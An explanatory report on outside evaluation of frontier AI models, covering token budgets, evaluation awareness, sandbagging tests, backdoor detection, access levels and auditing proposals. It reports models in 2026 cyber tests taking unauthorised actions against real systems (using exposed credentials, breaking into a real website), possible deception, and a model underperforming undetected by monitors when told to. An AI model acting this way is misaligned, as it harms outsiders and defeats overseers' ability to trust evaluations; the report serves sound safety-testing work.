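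A model that completed 10 of the 32 steps with the smaller budget would complete about 16 after a 59% improvement. If it also completed 16 with 50 million tokens, 16 would be a reasonable guess at its limit. But if the number is still rising at 100 million, the test ended before the model reached its limit. With a billion tokens it might complete 17 steps or all 32, and the test can't show which. The score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and an attacker who pays for more tokens may get further.

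Choosing a low limit is therefore one of the easiest ways to make a dangerous model look safe, even by accident. OpenAI's playbook says to report such a result as performance under a particular budget, not as the most the model can do.

A low success rate can mislead in the same way. GPT-5.5 completed the company network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate were 10% and attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The playbook therefore recommends reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the rate. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the rate. OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.6 reports two successes in ten for GPT-5.5 on the same range, and seven for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of the newer model.

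Some errors make a model look stronger than it is. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and were smaller and simpler than real ones, so finishing one doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company. A model can also earn points by exploiting a mistake in the scoring. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. After its reviewers removed successes that came from such exploits, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

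Refusals are another source of error, because a model that declines a hacking task scores the same as one that can't do it. OpenAI therefore gave both institutes a version of GPT-5.5 that refused less often. CAISI's experts mostly probed the launch version and switched to the other when the launch version refused.

### When the model recognises the test

A voting machine normally behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. The exceptions, like the red team's software for Sequoia's machine in California, need a dishonest programmer. But an AI model may learn during training to recognise tests, without anyone intending it. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that such a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better during testing than in ordinary use.

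Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In one test, the model had reason to believe that a high score might lead its developer to remove the ability being tested or cancel the release, which gave it an incentive to score below 50%. It answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. This is weaker evidence against sandbagging than it appears, because in 52% of the samples the model's written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it had recognised a test of its behaviour, compared with 0% when it was given the same questions without the incentive.

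The model may have answered honestly because it recognised that it was being tested, but there is some evidence against this. Only 0.4% of the answers were wrong, so even if all of them came from the 48% of samples where the model showed no clear sign of recognising the test, it was right more than 99% of the time in those samples too. But this assumes that the model writes down when it recognises a test, which it may not always do.

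If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, recognition lowers $d$ much as forbidding testers to use a route of attack does. Repeating the test helps if recognition varies at random between runs, but not if something in the design lets the model recognise the test every time.

*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* cites the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which Apollo said it couldn't properly judge whether the model was safe, partly because the model showed strong awareness that it was being tested. Declining to give a verdict was more useful than reporting a pass would have been.

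The figures for later models are difficult to interpret. Across its tests, Apollo found signs that the model recognized it was being tested in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, against 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. But OpenAI's earlier card gave 22.1% for GPT-5.5, so the rate apparently depends heavily on which version and which tests Apollo used. The lower rate is also not clearly good news because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the newer model may notice tests less often or may just mention them less often. In one of the sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring in about 70% of samples. For GPT-6 Astra, Forkast reported a rate of 41.1% when the model was set to reason at length.

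Reading a model's reasoning may also become less reliable as a check. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without its monitors detecting it, at least when researchers told it to try. This doesn't show that Astra would do so uninstructed, but it makes a clean result from the monitors weaker evidence than it was for earlier models. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card to say that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Dijkstra made roughly the same point about testing programs in 1970.

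Making tests more like ordinary work should help, since it gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. OpenAI did this when it compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, replaying more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A drawback of realistic tasks is that few of them give a model a strong reason to misbehave.

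### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, models in two sets of outside cyber evaluations acted against real systems on the internet. The testers had weakened the models' safeguards so that refusals and filters wouldn't hide what the models could do.

AISI's evaluation began on 25 July. The models had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI switched off the filters against hacking and gave the models live internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It told them which networks to attack and named some systems that were out of bounds, but it didn't tell them how they could use the internet. AISI later identified this omission as a possible cause of what happened.

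On 28 July, security staff at UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers. AISI reported that models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* attributes most of these actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5, and adds that AISI saw signs of possible deception and hadn't anticipated how serious the behaviour would be. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, says that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no real-world harm.

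GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions. OpenAI (2026) described them in a post on 4 August. In one, the model used an access credential that another company's model had left exposed on a public website, and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, though the set-up didn't work. Neither action was needed to finish the task.

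The second set of evaluations belonged to Irregular, a private company that tests models' hacking abilities. The models were supposed to have no internet access, and were told they had none, but someone had misconfigured the environment. In one test, the imaginary target happened to have the same name as a real website. An OpenAI model, apparently taking the site for part of the exercise, broke in through a basic security flaw, then found and used login details for it. Irregular told OpenAI that other developers' models had been involved in related incidents in the same environment.

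The two cases call for different remedies. Irregular never meant to connect its test to the internet, so it could have prevented the break-in without making the test less informative by checking the connection before starting and using a target name that nobody can register. AISI connected its test on purpose, because real attackers use the internet and a model without access might have failed only because it lacked a tool. Cutting the connection would have made the test safer but lowered $d$.

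AISI stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, but the evaluation had been running for three days by then. Irregular paused its evaluations, added safeguards to the environment and began writing guidance on containing such tests. OpenAI published plans to review how it and its outside testers agree on scope, internet access, weakened safeguards, credential handling, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test.

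Clearer instructions would be an easy improvement, but testers can't rely on a model to follow them, particularly when they are also testing whether it follows instructions. Constant monitoring and a short list of permitted websites would give more protection. Testers could also replace the internet with a sealed imitation, much as Swiss Post put up a replica of its voting server. That would protect outsiders best, but much of the web would be missing, and a model might well detect from this that it was in a test.

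## Rules and promises on access for outside testers of AI

Each AI developer negotiates separately with the government institutes and private red teams that test its models. If the two sides disagree about whether the testers had enough access, they have no common standard for settling the dispute. Researchers proposed several standards in 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators much the same access as their own employees have.

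### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what testers can do with a model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. It defines three levels of access, each including everything in the one before.

| Level | What testers can do | What the developer tells them | Flaws they are more likely to find |
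|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Query the model, including unfinished versions and versions without safety training; read its reasoning; switch filters off | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, list of safeguards, summary of internal results | Obvious jailbreaks and dangerous abilities |
| AL2, grey-box | Train the model further on their own examples; see the probability of each word and how the filters responded | How the developer ran its own tests; settings of the model and its tools | Rare answers, suppressed abilities, weak filters |
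| AL3, white-box | See and change the model's internal calculations; test the filters directly | Full internal reports, details of the training data, filter thresholds | Hidden behaviours, backdoors, deliberate underperformance |

Even AL1 gives testers much more access than a customer gets. Testers who can read the model's reasoning and switch off its filters can often tell whether it refused a task or couldn't do it. But they learn only from the prompts they try, which are a tiny share of those an attacker might use.

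AL2 helps testers assess the risk of rare answers. Suppose a dangerous answer is ten words long and the model gives each word in turn a probability of 0.4. The model would produce the whole answer with probability $0.4^{10}$, or about once in 10,000 attempts, so a tester who asked the question 1,000 times would have only about a 10% chance of seeing it. With access to the word probabilities, the tester could calculate the answer's probability directly, but only for an answer they had thought to check.

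Further training can also bring out an ability that safety training has suppressed. This matters especially if customers can train the model themselves, because an attacker could then bring out the ability too.

AL3 is for flaws that prompts are unlikely to reveal. A model with a backdoor misbehaves only when its input contains a particular trigger, like the "secret knock" that worried India's advisers. A tester who doesn't know the trigger will probably never type it, so the detection probability $d$ stays near zero however many prompts they try. Examining the model's internal calculations is another way to find the backdoor. The evidence that this works comes from models whose weights are public. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed commercial model, so its advantage there is likely but unproven.

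More of one kind of access doesn't fully make up for less of another. A complete description of the training data won't reveal most backdoors, and a team with only a week can't make much use of hundreds of pages of internal reports. A developer with little time for testing can compensate a little by showing testers the probabilities the model assigns to words, which let them make accurate estimates from fewer samples.

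The label for AL1, "minimal information", is somewhat misleading. The detailed list for that level includes the design of the filters and figures on how well they work, which the same paper elsewhere classes as "substantial" information. A developer that claims to offer AL1 should therefore say which items it provides.

### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to set out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the Code's central commitment on testing. Companies that sign the Code agree to give independent outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to internal parts of the model and versions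 without safeguards "where appropriate".

According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code is most specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. That is several times as long as testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Where it suits the risk and the method, evaluators must also get the model's specification, standing instructions, training data, test questions and earlier results. After release, signatories must give outside evaluators the versions with the fewest safeguards and the model's written reasoning.

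For much of the rest, the Code requires only what is "appropriate", which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively, and argue that AL1 is the minimum. One reason they give is that a company which must hand over a version without safeguards after release can't easily claim that doing so before release would be too dangerous. This inference is sensible, but a developer could dispute it. They accept that the Code is open to interpretation and that following best practice may not be enough to comply with it.

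The mapping is also somewhat circular, because the researchers worked out current practice mainly from what companies had publicly said they gave testers. If regulators define best practice the same way, developers can lower the standard they have to meet by all offering less. The standard can also rise. In January 2026, no developer appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. OpenAI exceeded that with GPT-5.6 the following summer, so other developers can no longer say that nobody allows more than the minimum.

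### Auditing the company as well as the model

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, that describe how confident a reader can be in an auditor's conclusions about a company's safety and security.

They want auditors to examine the company because a model can pass every test while its owner stores the weights carelessly, uses a more dangerous version internally, or changes a filter after the test. An AAL-2 auditor would have to check that the deployed model was the one tested.

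| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safety documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practices that differ from the documents |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Careless practices; favourable results chosen selectively | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training |
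| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that also defeats the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The costs are loose estimates, but they aren't outlandish given that California's 2007 review cost $1.8 million. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider AAL-3 very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible.

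The two sets of levels are easy to confuse. AL2 gives testers grey-box access to a model. An AAL-2 audit would include that access, but the auditors would also interview staff, read records of past decisions and repeat some of the developer's own tests. A developer could provide excellent access to its model and still deserve a low assurance level because nobody had checked anything else.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes rules for the disputes that came up in earlier tests. Auditors should state their questions, measurements and criteria for success before they see any results. They should choose their own methods and be free to widen the audit if they find something unexpected, which Brazil's electoral court largely prevented.

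If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it. Financial auditors already do this, and Bowen treated ES&S similarly in California, although someone still has to judge which reasons are good.

Under the proposal, the company's board would get the full report. The public would get a summary covering the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and anything the auditors had to leave out, and the auditor would confirm that the summary was fair. The company could correct factual errors, and an arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions. Findings would lapse after a significant change to the model or its safeguards. OpenAI's published contract terms are more restrictive, since testers need OpenAI's written approval before they publish.

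Choosing and paying the auditor is harder to get right. A rule that payment can't depend on the result helps, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. In other industries, auditors try to keep any one client below 10% or 15% of their fees. An AI auditor would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay under 15%, and there are not many frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues want progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors. At AAL-3, they would require the money to come from someone other than the company under audit.

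Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain from more demand for audits. This is a good reason for somebody else to check the costs and timetables, though it doesn't undermine the argument.

### Theft, leaks and staff time

Developers object to deeper access mainly because testers might steal the model or leak its weaknesses, and because supervising testers takes up the time of busy staff.

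Hurel and colleagues examined the first two with 39 experts. Their matrix rates most combinations of access type and security risk as low, medium or high. Letting someone query a model carries a high risk of jailbreaks. It also carries a medium risk of theft, because they could train a copy on the model's answers. Letting them read the model's internal parts raises the risk of theft to high. Letting them change those parts is the most dangerous overall, because they could remove the safeguards or add a backdoor. Sharing test results carries a high risk of accidental exposure.

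These ratings are expert judgements, and RUSI calls them indicative because some of the risks are still hypothetical. Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in emphasising the dangers of access, though the report says it doesn't necessarily represent Google's views. The matrix rates the danger of giving testers access to a model's internals, but not the danger of missing a backdoor because nobody had that access. A developer would need to weigh its ratings against something like Charnock and colleagues' levels.

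The matrix supports the testers in one respect, because it shows that ordinary querying, which is open to paying customers, already carries risks. OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have copied its models by sending them large numbers of automated queries. Restricting a few vetted testers to ordinary queries does little to prevent such copying while the public can send the same queries.

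The objection about theft is based on a real case. In February 2023 Meta gave copies of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. If the weights instead stay on the developer's computers and testers work through a controlled connection, they can examine a great deal without being able to copy the model. Some risk remains, because researchers have worked out details of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to words.

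Developers already use this kind of connection. OpenAI has let outsiders train its models on their own examples and see word probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have shown government testers how their filters responded. A newer option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can hide the developer's model from the tester and the tester's questions from the developer. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried one, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

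The usual protections against leaked weaknesses are confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, records of what each tester did, and rooms where people can read documents but not remove them. These are routine in other industries. Smart-card laboratories handle source code, and Sequoia's reviewers read source code in a locked room.

Such controls can also weaken a test. RUSI suggests environments from which testers can't export anything. If a developer later denies a finding, a tester who had to leave the records behind may be unable to prove the finding. The two sides could avoid this by agreeing beforehand to leave a sealed copy of the records with a third party they both trust.

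Giving testers access also takes up staff time, as OpenAI's weekly meetings with AISI suggest. Standard contracts would shorten negotiations, and a company could appoint one person to deal with the testers. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has published a first standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues think leading developers could offer AL2 now, and existing practices suggest they are right.

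### Testers without an invitation

Someone who wants to test a commercial AI model without an agreement with its developer has to do it as a customer. Developers' terms of service and their measures against misuse can make this risky. A researcher trying to get instructions for a weapon looks much like a criminal doing the same, and the developer may ban both. Brundage and colleagues warn that fear of losing an account, or of legal action, discourages people from testing and from publishing what they find.

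They recommend a safe harbour, meaning legal or contractual protection for people who meet stated conditions. Researchers would have to follow published rules, report flaws responsibly, and avoid taking sensitive information or breaking other laws. In return, the developer could not sue them or close their accounts for legitimate testing. A company can promise this without waiting for legislation. In 2019, Swiss Post similarly protected participants from prosecution if they followed its code of conduct.

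A safe harbour has weaknesses too. If the two sides dispute whether a researcher met the conditions, somebody has to settle it afterwards, and an automatic system may have closed the researcher's account long before then. Special accounts for registered researchers would help, but they would exclude people who don't want to register. Invited auditors might need protection as well, because a company could sue them over a critical report that lowered its share price. But if the law protects auditors too much, there may be nobody to hold responsible when an audited system causes harm.

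People who study voting machines faced a different legal obstacle. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally forbids Americans to break a digital lock on software, even on a machine they own. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and in October 2015 granted one for good-faith security research that specifically included voting machines. It let researchers get past the lock without the maker's permission if they obtained the machine lawfully, worked in a controlled setting and obeyed other laws.

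A copyright exemption for security research would be much less useful for testing a commercial AI model than for testing a voting machine. A researcher can buy a used voting machine and take it home, but the AI model stays on its developer's computers, and the developer can close the researcher's account without bringing a copyright case. The Librarian of Congress turned down a proposed exemption for research on generative AI in 2024.

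### The promises of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was giving outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). He made the promise in an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes the access as "employee-level". Amodei said evaluators should be able to check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine during training whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also adopt the approach.

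Access during training would be a large improvement on the week or two that testers often get before a release. Evaluators could raise a problem while there was still time to change the model, and could see how the company behaved outside formal tests. But "employee-level" is vague, because companies don't show every employee everything. Under AAL-3, by comparison, auditors would have the authority to examine any system, process or decision.

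Outlook India's report doesn't specify who chooses or pays the evaluators, to whom they report incidents, whether they can publish without permission, or what the company must do if they find something seriously wrong. These terms could matter more to the public than the depth of access. Suppose an embedded evaluator would find a dangerous flaw nine times in ten, but the public would hear about only three in ten of those findings. For the public, $d$ is then 0.27. A less privileged tester who found the flaw four times in ten and always published would give a $d$ of 0.4, so the public could learn more from that tester's failure to find anything.

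Legislation could settle what happens after a model does badly in testing. In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that he wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators inspect aircraft before they fly. Anthropic had previously backed what The Decoder calls transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois, but Amodei argued that these were no longer enough.

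In November, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for AI legislation and lists what Anthropic has done voluntarily to follow them. He writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi notes that Amodei presents his five main elements as a minimum and opposes a broad federal law that would override state rules. But thezvi considers even the standards that Anthropic holds up as an example to other companies "woefully inadequate".

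The difference between "willing" and "required" matters most when evaluators find a serious flaw shortly before a planned release. A company that has only made a promise can still decide that the flaw isn't serious enough to delay the release. To prevent this, it would have to publish in advance which findings would stop a release and who would decide whether a finding qualifies.
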